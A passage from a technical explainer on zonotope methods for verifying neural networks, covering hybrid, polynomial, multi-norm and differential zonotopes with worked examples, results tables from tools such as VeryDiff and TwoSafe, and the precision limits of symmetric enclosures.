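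At an unstable ReLU, an approximate star analysis usually makes the output y a new symbol and constrains it with the triangle's three inequalities. For x = ε₁ these are y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which describe the same set as PyRAT's two constraints on DeepZ's form. An exact analysis instead splits the star in two at each unstable ReLU, setting y = x where x ≥ 0 and y = 0 where x ≤ 0. After k unstable ReLUs, one star can become 2ᵏ stars.

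### A symbol that selects the branch

A hybrid zonotope in the control-theory sense, which has binary symbols each equal to −1 or 1, can represent all of these pieces as one set. Fixing the binary symbols leaves a constrained zonotope, so m binary symbols describe a union of up to 2ᵐ such zonotopes. The union need not be convex.

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, use one binary symbol β to select the branch of a ReLU. For x between −1 and 1, they start with the parallelogram

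x = 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂, y = 0.5 + 0.5η₁,

where the η's are ordinary noise symbols. Its corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the graph of the ReLU is its lower right boundary. A second parallelogram has the same shape, but β determines its position:

x = β + 0.5η₃ + 0.5η₄, y = 0.5β + 0.5η₃.

They then require the two expressions for x to be equal, and likewise the two for y, which leaves only the points in both parallelograms.

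If β = −1, the first expression makes y at least 0 and the second makes it at most 0, so y = 0. This forces η₁ = −1, and x = −0.5 + 0.5η₂ covers [−1, 0], which is the inactive branch. If β = 1, equating the expressions for y gives η₃ = η₁, and equating those for x then gives η₂ = η₄ + 2. That is possible only if η₂ = 1 and η₄ = −1, so x = 0.5 + 0.5η₁ = y, which is the active branch. Together, the two cases give exactly the bent line. For the range [−a, a], the construction is the same with everything multiplied by a.

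Each ReLU therefore needs four continuous symbols, one binary symbol and two equations. A third equation connects its input x to the outputs of the previous layer. A network with N ReLUs and n inputs that range over a box has

n + 4N continuous symbols, N binary symbols and 3N constraints.

One network in the paper, trained to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂), has two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons. With n = 2 and N = 40, the set has 162 continuous symbols, 40 binary symbols and 120 constraints. The binary symbols have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, but only 829 satisfy the constraints. Each corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive neurons and to one flat facet of the network's graph.

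The set contains the inputs together with the outputs, so the verifier can reuse it for many questions. To analyse a smaller input region, the verifier adds constraints on the inputs, without processing the layers again. The set also remains exact however the network recombines its neurons. For example, the difference between two ReLUs with the same input is exactly 0, because both sets of equations determine y from the same x.

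### Range queries with binary symbols

The number of symbols grows only linearly with the size of the network, but computing a neuron's range is still hard. Finding its minimum over a hybrid zonotope requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can take only discrete values. In the worst case, a solver may have to consider all 2ᴺ combinations of binary values. In practice, it uses a form of branch and bound, fixing binary symbols one at a time and solving linear programs to rule out whole groups of combinations. Lemesle and colleagues, who also implemented these sets in PyRAT, conclude that the representation moves the problem's complexity to the solver and works only on small networks for now.

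When a linear program inside the solver lets β take any value between −1 and 1, the points that satisfy the ReLU's equations are exactly those of the triangle over [−a, a]. The bound a must be at least as large as any value x can take, but a much larger a slows the solver, because the triangle is then loose and rules out few combinations of binary values.

The largest network that Ortiz and colleagues tested had 40 ReLUs. They also tested a classifier with ten ReLUs that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7 and labels 99.5% of test images correctly. They took the average image of each digit, let every pixel vary by a fraction of its standard deviation, and computed the exact range of the output. At a fraction of about 0.3, the classifier already mislabelled some images in the set, although people could still recognise the digits.

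A third network, with 12 ReLUs, controls a simple moving object. Ortiz and colleagues followed the object for five time steps, which takes 60 binary symbols, but only 8 combinations of their values were possible from the chosen starting region. The number of possible combinations can also rise quickly. Koeln and colleagues followed a nonlinear system with a conventional controller for 12 steps. The number of binary symbols rose from 44 after the first step to 528 after the last, and the number of non-empty pieces from 38 to 4,732. Finding and plotting the pieces took 1 second for the first step and 482 seconds for the last. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the use of these sets to recurrent networks in a control loop.

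### Training with binary symbols

Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, train networks so that their outputs avoid an unsafe region. A mixed-integer program can determine whether any output is unsafe, but a yes-or-no answer gives the optimiser no direction for changing the weights, so Chung and Kousik measure how close the network is to being safe.

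Safety can be checked by letting the noise symbols of the input set range over [−r, r] instead of [−1, 1] and looking for r*, the smallest r at which some output is unsafe. If r* is above 1, no input in the original set produces an unsafe output, so the network is safe. For example, suppose the network computes ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1] and outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe. Then r* = 0.8, because 0.8 is the smallest x that produces an unsafe output. If training multiplies the output by 0.7, x must be at least about 1.14 to produce an unsafe output, so r* rises to about 1.14 and the network is safe.

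The loss is 1 − r*, which training has to make negative. Since r* comes from a mixed-integer program, its gradient is often zero or undefined, so Chung and Kousik compute the gradient from a linear program in which the binary symbols can take any value between −1 and 1. This enlarges the set and makes the network look less safe than it is. The effect is strong in their main experiment because they used a = 50 for every ReLU. A network is therefore often safe well before the approximate loss turns negative, so they solve an exact mixed-integer program every five iterations and stop once it proves that no output is unsafe.

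The networks in the main experiment had two inputs and two outputs, and some of their outputs initially fell in an unsafe square. The table gives the times for four of the eight network sizes.

| Hidden neurons | Training, per iteration | Exact check | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 s | 0.01 s | 0.1 s |
| 120 | 1.2 s | 0.1 s | 11 s |
| 240, in one layer | 11.9 s | 0.3 s | 48 s |
| 240, in three layers | 11.8 s | 1.4 s | 49 s |

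An earlier method from the same research group, based on constrained zonotopes, took almost 27 minutes for 20 neurons and ran out of time with 30. The exact check was surprisingly fast, given its exponential worst case. With 240 neurons, almost all of the time was spent computing the gradient, which requires inverting large matrices. Chung and Kousik ran each setting only once, and their networks had two inputs, far fewer than the 784 pixels of a digit image.

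They also trained a controller with three hidden neurons to keep a moving object inside a non-convex region, which took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds. The result depended heavily on the optimiser's settings. They then trained a driving policy for a car that has to drift into a parking space between obstacles. The guarantee for this policy is weaker because a second neural network predicts the car's motion, and they estimated that network's largest error from samples.

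### Products of symbols

Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of noise symbols. For a vector of neurons, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) define them by expressions of the form

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ,

where the α's and β's range over [−1, 1], the gᵢ and hⱼ are vectors, and the exponents E are whole numbers. The β's appear only on their own, like the symbols of a plain zonotope, and usually stand for approximation errors. If all the exponents were 0 or 1 and no two α's were multiplied together, the whole set would be a plain zonotope.

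The simplest non-convex example is the pair (ε₁, ε₁²), which traces a parabola. Because products of symbols are allowed, squaring x = 2 + ε₁ gives exactly 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₁², with no extra error symbol. Affine layers are still exact because they only multiply the vectors by the weight matrix.

A ReLU still requires an approximation, but it can be a curve. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and |x| − x² always lies between 0 and 0.25. ReLU(x) therefore lies between 0.5x + 0.5x² and the same curve raised by 0.125. For x = ε₁ this gives

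y = 0.0625 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₁² + 0.0625ε₂.

The vertical gap is 0.125, a quarter of DeepZ's 0.5. For another range [l, u], the verifier can choose any quadratic q and compute the largest and smallest values of ReLU(x) − q(x). This difference is quadratic on each side of zero, so the verifier only needs to check l, 0, u and the turning points.

The table compares the four enclosures of a ReLU with x = ε₁. The last two columns give the range of the difference between two identical ReLUs and the computation needed to find a range.

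| Shape | Area | Range of y | Difference | To find a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zonotope (DeepZ) | 1 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | Add absolute values |
| Constrained zonotope | 0.5 | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | Solve a linear program |
| Polynomial zonotope (quadratic) | 0.25 | [−0.125, 1.125] | [−0.125, 0.125] | Bound a polynomial |
| Hybrid zonotope with binary symbols | 0 | [0, 1] | 0 | Solve a mixed-integer program |

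*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), which introduced this approach to network verification, makes a similar comparison with the triangle and the parallelogram. It argues that the output sets of neural networks usually have complicated shapes, so convex enclosures are often too loose for a proof.

### Bounding a polynomial

A tighter enclosure helps only if the verifier can bound its range tightly. Finding the exact range of a polynomial in many variables is hard in general. A fast method bounds each term separately, with even powers between 0 and 1 and all other products between −1 and 1, but it ignores how the terms depend on each other.

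The two-neuron network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how much can be lost. Its true maximum is 2, and DeepZ's upper bound is 2.5. With the quadratic enclosure, the output is

1.0625 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.125ε₁² − 0.25ε₁ε₂ + 0.125ε₂² + 0.0625ε₃.

The largest value of this polynomial is 2.125, a clear improvement, but bounding its terms separately gives 2.625, which is worse than DeepZ's bound. The three quadratic terms come from expanding 0.125(ε₁ − ε₂)². They cancel at ε₁ = ε₂ = 1, but their separate upper bounds add up to 0.5.

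The verifier can recover part of the gain by splitting the range of ε₂. If it considers [−1, 0] and [0, 1] separately and rewrites the polynomial around the middle of each half, the term-by-term bounds are 2.25 and 2.375. It can do this on the final polynomial without rerunning the network analysis.

Polynomials also grow quickly with depth, because a quadratic enclosure at every layer can double the degree. Ten layers could produce degree 1,024. Verifiers therefore limit the degree and the number of terms and enclose the rest in simpler error terms. Even when the degree is limited, the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of symbols. A polynomial of degree 4 has at most 15 terms with two symbols, but about 16 billion with the 784 symbols of a digit image. Practical methods have to store only the terms that matter or restrict the inputs to a few directions.

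### Analog circuits

Polynomial terms are most natural when a few uncertain quantities affect a whole network. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues study networks built as analog circuits, which use little power but vary from chip to chip because of small manufacturing differences. They found that two properties of the transistors caused most of the variation in their circuit, and that a polynomial of degree 3 in these properties, plus a small error, could describe each of the circuit's 64 possible weights. The symbols for these two properties therefore appear in the weights of every layer, and multiplying uncertain weights by uncertain neuron values produces products of symbols.

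The usual way to test such a circuit is to simulate it many times with random variations. The table compares how long 1,000 simulations and one polynomial zonotope analysis take for a single input. It also gives the share of test inputs for which the analysis proved the correct label when the two properties could vary by one, two or three standard deviations.

| Network | Simulations | Analysis | Accuracy without variation | Proved, 1 s.d. | Proved, 2 s.d. | Proved, 3 s.d. |
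|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 h | 9.5 s | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris (flower species) | 14 min | 1.2 s | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 8.2 h | 1.8 s | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 23.4 h | 3.4 s | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

The analysis also needs 12 minutes of simulation to fit the polynomials, but only once per circuit design. On one Iris example, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues could prove the label with polynomial zonotopes but not with plain zonotopes, which required them to reduce the weight model to degree 1. This reduction made the enclosures much larger.

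The proofs apply to the fitted model, and only when its properties stay within the chosen limits. At three standard deviations, the enclosures contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated outputs on average, so a few chips could behave differently. The networks were also very small. The breast cancer network has 24 hidden neurons, and its output already varied widely.

### Choosing the polynomial

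With smooth activation functions, a proof's success can depend on which polynomial approximates the function. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives at the centre of the input range. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at points spread over the whole range.

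The difference between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials is greatest for wide ranges. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth for all real numbers, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers ±πi, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| < π. On [−4, 4], the Taylor polynomial's largest error grows from 0.82 at degree 4 to 2.1 at degree 8 and about 700 at degree 32, although the sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1. The largest errors of the Chebyshev polynomials of the same degrees are 0.031, 0.0018 and less than a billionth. Xie and Alanwar prove that, in general, raising the Taylor degree eventually makes the error grow if the range extends beyond the distance to the nearest complex singularity, while a Chebyshev polynomial of high enough degree can reach any accuracy on a range of any width.

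The gains on whole networks were smaller. One test used a classifier for points in the plane, with six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons. When each coordinate could vary by 0.18, the analysis failed to prove the label on 58% of the plane with degree-4 Taylor polynomials and on 52% with Chebyshev polynomials. When each coordinate could vary by 0.08, it failed on 19.1% and 18.0%.

Another test used an MNIST classifier with the same hidden layers and varied the brightness and contrast of the whole image, which takes only two symbols. Interval arithmetic proved nothing for any of 60 digits. When only the contrast changed, by up to 30%, the Chebyshev version proved the label over the full range for 58 digits and the Taylor version for 52.

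For small perturbations, the two versions gave nearly identical bounds, since the activation functions are almost straight over a narrow range. Chebyshev polynomials also had no advantage on ReLU networks, because no polynomial can reproduce the ReLU's bend at zero.

*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025) combines polynomial terms and binary symbols for systems that switch between several modes and follow nonlinear rules in each. The binary symbols select the mode, and the polynomial terms describe the curved set of states within it.

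### Multi-norm zonotopes

The previous variants describe the outputs of nonlinear layers more closely, while multi-norm zonotopes can describe other input regions, such as the Euclidean ball, which a plain zonotope can only approximate. A multi-norm zonotope has a second group of symbols φ₁, …, φₖ that must satisfy φ₁² + … + φₖ² ≤ 1. Setting xᵢ = cᵢ + δφᵢ gives exactly the ball of radius δ around c. If a neuron has coefficients a₁, …, aₖ on these symbols, they add √(a₁² + … + aₖ²) to its radius, instead of the sum of their absolute values. For instance, the sum of 784 pixels can change by up to 28δ over the ball, while a box with the same δ for each pixel would allow 784δ. Ranges remain exact and take only slightly more computation than before, and a ReLU can use DeepZ's rule with an ordinary error symbol.

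*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced this domain in a verifier called DeepT. The domain can also limit the sum |φ₁| + … + |φₖ|, in which case the group contributes only its largest absolute coefficient. DeepT handles transformers, the networks behind language models, and has rules for softmax and for products of neurons. It could prove robustness to perturbations that were on average 28 times as large as those the best earlier method could handle. It also proved that classifications of long texts stay the same when any of the words are replaced by synonyms. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

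## Can zonotopes compare two networks, or two runs of one network?

Engineers often change a network after testing it, for example by pruning it (removing weights that matter little) or storing its numbers with fewer bits. They then need to know whether the new network still behaves like the old one on every input in some region. A related question is whether a single network can give different labels to two nearby inputs anywhere in the input space. Both questions concern the difference between two computations, which zonotopes can bound. The bound is usually much tighter if the verifier tracks the difference from the first layer on.

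### Why subtracting two outputs is not enough

A verifier could pass the same input zonotope through both networks and subtract the output forms. The input symbols cancel to the extent that the networks agree. But the error symbols do not cancel because each analysis adds its own, as in the earlier case of two ReLUs with the same input.

Take two identical copies of the small network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between 0 and 1. DeepZ's rule gives their outputs the forms

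1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃
1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₄.

The computed difference is 0.25ε₃ − 0.25ε₄, which ranges over [−0.5, 0.5], although the true difference is always 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* uses a looser ReLU rule in the same example and gets [−1, 1]. In a larger network, every unstable ReLU adds to this excess twice, once for each copy.

### A third zonotope for the difference

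Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, solve this problem with differential zonotopes, which they implemented in a tool called VeryDiff. The tool carries three zonotopes with shared noise symbols through the layers together, one for each network and one that encloses the difference between the networks' values. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at exactly 0.

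Suppose that an affine layer computes Wv + b in the first network and W′v′ + b′ in the second, and let d = v − v′. The difference between the outputs is

Wd + (W − W′)v′ + (b − b′).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference this layer introduces. VeryDiff substitutes the difference zonotope for d and the second network's zonotope for v′, so the step adds no error.

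For a ReLU, let v and v′ be the inputs of the same neuron in the two networks. The rule depends on which of the two ReLUs are stable:

- If both are active, the difference stays d, and if both are inactive, it becomes 0.
- If one is inactive and the other is not, the difference is the other's output, with a minus sign if that output belongs to the second network.
- If one is active and the other unstable, VeryDiff adds a correction to d. For an unstable v and an active v′, the new difference is ReLU(v) − v′ = d + ReLU(−v), and the tool encloses ReLU(−v) between two parallel lines.
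- If both are unstable, the new difference lies between 0 and d, because a ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference.

In the last case, VeryDiff encloses the new difference between parallel lines too. If d has the range [L, U] with L ≤ 0 ≤ U, the new form is

λd + ν − μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = U/(U − L), ν = −λL and μ = max(−L, U)/2.

The size of the new error, μ, depends only on how far apart the networks already are at this neuron, not on how widely the neuron itself varies. For two identical copies, W − W′ and b − b′ are 0, so d stays 0 through every affine layer. At an unstable ReLU, L and U are then both 0, so μ and ν are 0 too. λ becomes 0/0, but it can take any value because it only multiplies 0, so the final bound on the difference is exactly 0.

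The method also works well when the networks differ slightly. Suppose the second copy computes x₁ − 0.9x₂ instead of x₁ − x₂. The two versions of this neuron differ by d = −0.1x₂, which lies in [−0.1, 0]. Both versions are unstable, so the rule gives λ = 0, ν = 0 and μ = 0.05, and the difference after the ReLU again lies in [−0.1, 0]. The other hidden neuron is the same in both networks, so the output difference has the same bound. This bound is exact, since the difference is −0.1 at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and 0 at x₂ = 0. Subtracting two separate DeepZ analyses gives about [−0.53, 0.50].

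### Pruned and encrypted networks

To prove that two networks' outputs differ by less than a given tolerance, VeryDiff computes the range of the final difference zonotope. If the range is too wide, the tool splits the input region.

Teuber and colleagues tested this on pruned networks. VeryDiff proved 150 equivalences for the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots on avoiding collisions, and 352 for MNIST networks. α,β-CROWN proved 121 and 175. On the ACAS Xu properties that both tools proved or disproved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many of the MNIST equivalences with the third zonotope as without it, which is the clearest evidence that the third zonotope helps. The advantage can shrink when the weights differ more or when ReLU errors build up over many layers.

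Differential zonotopes have since been used in encrypted computation. The CKKS encryption scheme lets a server run a network on data it cannot read, but supports only addition, multiplication and rotation of arrays. Engineers therefore replace each activation function with a polynomial, which is accurate only over a limited range. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) used existing verifiers to choose ranges that no permitted input can push a neuron outside. They then used differential zonotopes to bound how far the polynomial network's output can be from the original's. When they instead estimated the ranges of one CIFAR-10 network from sample images, small rotations and noise pushed neurons out of range on 46.7% of the test images. The certified version had no such failures and an accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 77.3%.

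### Networks with fewer bits

A quantised network stores its weights and neuron values as small integers. After each hidden layer, it rounds every value to the nearest integer and clamps the result between 0 and a maximum C. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, from November 2026, bounds the difference between the outputs of such a network and the original network.

Its main new tool is a rule that encloses rounding and limiting together, with one new noise symbol where two separate rules would need two. Suppose that x lies between −3 and 5 and C is larger than 5. The output is a staircase that stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and reaches 5 at x = 4.5. The rule gives

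y = (2/3)x + 5/6 + (7/6)ε_new.

The upper line passes through (−3, 0) and (4.5, 5), where the staircase reaches its last step. The parallel lower line passes through (0.5, 0), where the first step begins. No other pair of parallel lines enclosing the staircase has a smaller vertical gap.

Unlike VeryDiff, this method analyses the two networks separately, without shared input symbols, and subtracts the results at the end. A test with shared input symbols gave almost the same average width, 361.2 compared with 361.1, which suggests that error symbols from the hidden layers account for most of the width.

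The experiments used ten ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. All the input regions were boxes around a single point. The baseline was the symbolic analysis in QEBVerif, an earlier tool that tracks the difference layer by layer. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the output difference.

| Input may vary by | Plain zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif |
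|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took at most 3 milliseconds per analysis, constrained zonotopes between 0.09 and 0.69 seconds, and QEBVerif between 0.42 and 0.66 seconds. Constrained zonotopes gave the tightest bounds for the two smallest regions, and QEBVerif for the other three.

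The bounds for large regions are too wide to show much about quantisation. More bits should bring the two networks closer together, but at 0.074 both zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, while QEBVerif's bound tightened. Almost all of the zonotope bounds' width there must come from the looseness of the two separate analyses, the same problem as with the identical copies. The study did not test its rounding rule in a differential zonotope or include QEBVerif's slower second stage, which tightens the bounds with integer programming.

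### When the label must stay the same

For a classifier, the important question is often whether two networks choose the same label. A tight bound on the difference between their outputs helps surprisingly little in proving this. Suppose label A's score exceeds label B's by m in the first network, and the second network's margin differs from m by at most 0.1. If the first network chooses A, we know only that m is at least 0, so the second network's margin could be as low as −0.1 and it could choose B. Teuber and colleagues found that the difference zonotope slowed these proofs down.

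It becomes useful if the proof covers only inputs on which the first network is confident. Classifiers usually convert their scores z₁, z₂, … into confidences with the softmax function, which divides exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all labels. If label i has a confidence of at least τ, then

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)) for every other label j.

At τ = 0.9 the required margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. If a second network's margins differ from the first's by less than that, it must assign the same label. The margin inequalities are linear, so a verifier can add them to a linear program over the noise symbols. They describe the confident outputs exactly when there are two labels, but with more labels they also admit some less confident outputs. For example, with five labels and τ = 0.9, an output with a confidence of 0.69 can satisfy them.

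Teuber and colleagues tested this property on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. VeryDiff proved it in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18.

### Robustness for every input

The same idea makes it possible to state robustness for a whole input space. Requiring local robustness around every input would rule out all useful classifiers, because wherever two labels meet, there are inputs arbitrarily close together with different labels. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this by ignoring inputs on which the network is unsure. Their definition requires that

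if x and y are at most δ apart and the confidence at x is above τ, then x and y have the same label.

This version is asymmetric because it allows any confidence at y. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, published in June 2026 by a group including Athavale and Teuber, proposes a symmetric version, which applies only if the confidence is above τ at both x and y. The symmetric version suits systems that reject uncertain answers or send them to a person.

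The paper gives an example where the two versions differ. Suppose a network has a single input x and gives its two labels the scores x and 0. Its confidence is at least 0.75 when x is at least ln 3 (about 1.1) or at most −ln 3. Confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.2 apart, so the network is symmetrically robust for δ = 1.5 and τ = 0.75. It is not asymmetrically robust, because the confident input 1.1 is only 1.5 away from −0.4, which has the other label.

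### Encoding all pairs of nearby inputs

To prove either version, a verifier has to compare two runs of one network on different inputs, so the difference no longer starts at 0. The three input forms must cover exactly the pairs (x, y) that lie in the permitted region and are at most δ apart. For one input between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, several obvious encodings fail:

- Using 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ for both x and y, with a difference of 0.1ε₂, is unsound. The first two forms are always equal, so they omit pairs such as (0, 0.1).
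- Using 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ for x and 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ for y allows every pair, including (0, 1). The difference then ranges over [−1, 1], ten times too wide.
- Replacing that difference with 0.1ε₃ gives it the right range but disconnects it from x and y. The ReLU step sometimes subtracts a multiple of x from the difference, and nothing would cancel.
- Using 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ for x and adding 0.1ε₂ to obtain y is sound, but y then ranges over [−0.1, 1.1]. The verifier could fail because of inputs that are not permitted. Reducing the coefficient of ε₁ to 0.4 fixes the range of y but limits x to [0.1, 0.9], which is unsound.

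The encoding that works, called a differential halo zonotope, gives the two runs one shared symbol and one private symbol each. For an input with centre c and radius r, the forms are

x = c + (r − δ/2)ε₁ + (δ/2)ε₂
y = c + (r − δ/2)ε₁ + (δ/2)ε₃
x − y = (δ/2)ε₂ − (δ/2)ε₃.

In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃. Both range over [0, 1], and their difference, 0.05ε₂ − 0.05ε₃, ranges over [−0.1, 0.1]. The shared symbol ε₁ sets a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and the private symbols ε₂ and ε₃ let x and y each move up to 0.05 from it. Every permitted pair can be reached by setting the shared point halfway between x and y, or at the nearer limit if the halfway point lies outside that range. The paper proves that the encoding is exact using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

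Sharing symbols gives a tighter range when a ReLU step subtracts 0.5x from the difference x − y. The halo encoding gives the exact range of x − y − 0.5x, which is [−0.55, 0.05]. Encoding the difference as 0.1ε₃, which shares no symbols with x, gives the wider range [−0.6, 0.1].

The rest of the analysis follows VeryDiff, but it is simpler because both runs use the same weights, so an affine layer multiplies the difference by W. In the small two-input network, with δ = 0.1 for each input, the true change in the output is at most 0.2. The difference zonotope gives a bound of 0.3. Subtracting the outputs of two DeepZ analyses gives 0.7, even when both analyses start from the same halo encoding.

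### Splitting symbols

When a proof fails, the verifier has to divide the problem, but halving the input region would be unsound here. If one subproblem restricts both inputs to [0, 0.5] and the other restricts both to [0.5, 1], neither covers the pair (0.48, 0.52), whose two inputs might get different labels.

TwoSafe, the tool built on this method, splits the range of a noise symbol instead. Restricting ε₁ to [−1, 0] lets x and y range over [0, 0.55], and restricting it to [0, 1] lets them range over [0.45, 1]. The two parts overlap by δ, so every permitted pair lies in at least one of them. TwoSafe can also split the private symbols. It splits the symbol with the largest estimated influence on the output.

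For each pair of different labels, the tool then uses linear programs to look for symbol values at which the first run gives one label and the second run gives the other, with the margins that τ requires. If no pair of labels has a solution in any part, the property holds.

### TwoSafe's results

Athavale and colleagues checked their property by joining two copies of the network and passing the result to Marabou, an exact solver. They report networks of up to 50 neurons, and the TwoSafe paper reports that the largest has 15 ReLUs. They proved that one network, which predicts credit risk from personal data, is robust for confidences above 0.75. Their method approximates softmax with straight segments, which is accurate for two labels but can understate a confidence by about a third for five.

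TwoSafe handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs. The table shows selected results, with a two-hour limit per run. Where a time is listed, the tool proved the property. The last column gives the earlier tool's result for the asymmetric version.

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | δ | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (bar exam results) | 7 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
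| LHC (particle jets) | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout | False counterexample |
| LHC | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | 58 s | False counterexample |
| LHC | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s | False counterexample |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | 6,914 s | Timeout |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s | Timeout |
| HAR (human activity) | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s | Out of memory |
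| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s | Out of memory |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | 11 s | Out of memory |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s | Out of memory |

The number of ReLUs does not determine how hard a proof is. The HAR network, which recognises activities such as walking from sensor data, is the largest, but TwoSafe proved its properties without splitting any symbols. Its training penalised large weights, which is known to make verification easier. The deeper ACAS Xu network needed 168,798 splits for the symmetric proof at τ = 0.6 and 2,838 at τ = 0.99. A higher τ leaves fewer pairs to rule out, so the proof is easier but covers less.

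TwoSafe has no dedicated search for counterexamples and can miss real ones. For example, the pair it found for HAR at δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.6 also violates the asymmetric version, but the asymmetric run ended without an answer.

The "global" proofs for HAR cover the whole normalised input space, where δ = 0.01 is 1/200 of each sensor's range, but those for ACAS Xu cover only a box that is narrow in three of the five inputs. A proof can also hold trivially, because no input in the region reaches the required confidence. TwoSafe found sufficiently confident inputs for every network except ACAS Xu, so its ACAS Xu proofs may not apply to any actual input.

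## Why can a zonotope analysis miss a true property, and can its proof be wrong?

When a zonotope verifier answers "unknown" for a robust network, it is because the ReLU enclosures added spurious points. Better rules can avoid some of these points, but others are unavoidable because a zonotope must be symmetric.

### Points that symmetry adds

Suppose a layer has ten ReLUs whose outputs each range from 0 to 1, and no input activates more than one of them. The sum of the outputs never exceeds 1. A zonotope that gives the exact range of each neuron has its centre at (0.5, …, 0.5). If some input leaves all ten inactive, the zonotope contains the origin and therefore also its reflection through the centre, (1, …, 1). Its upper bound on the sum is therefore 10.

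A different zonotope could give the exact range of the sum, but its centre coordinates would have to add up to 0.5, so at least one neuron would have a centre value of 0.05 or less. The zonotope also contains the point where this neuron is 1 and the others are 0, along with that point's mirror image through the centre, where the neuron's value is −0.9 or lower. Therefore, no single zonotope can be exact for both the sum and the separate neurons.

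DeepZ adds more points because it encloses each ReLU separately. For inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, the sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2, because it equals 2x₁ if both ReLUs are active and x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ if only one is. DeepZ's form for the sum is 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, which can reach 3. Replacing the parallelograms with triangles doesn't lower this bound, because the upper edges are the same.

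*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues) addresses this with k-ReLU, which encloses the outputs of up to k ReLUs jointly. For the two ReLUs above, the smallest convex shape around all combinations of inputs and outputs gives the correct maximum of 2. That shape isn't a zonotope, so the verifier can no longer find ranges by adding absolute values.

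### When a box does better

A zonotope can also be less precise than a box, because DeepZ's enclosure of an unstable ReLU includes negative outputs. Let x₁ and x₂ vary independently between −1 and 1, and let s = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). A box analysis gives the exact range, [0, 2]. DeepZ gives

s = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.25ε₃ + 0.25ε₄,

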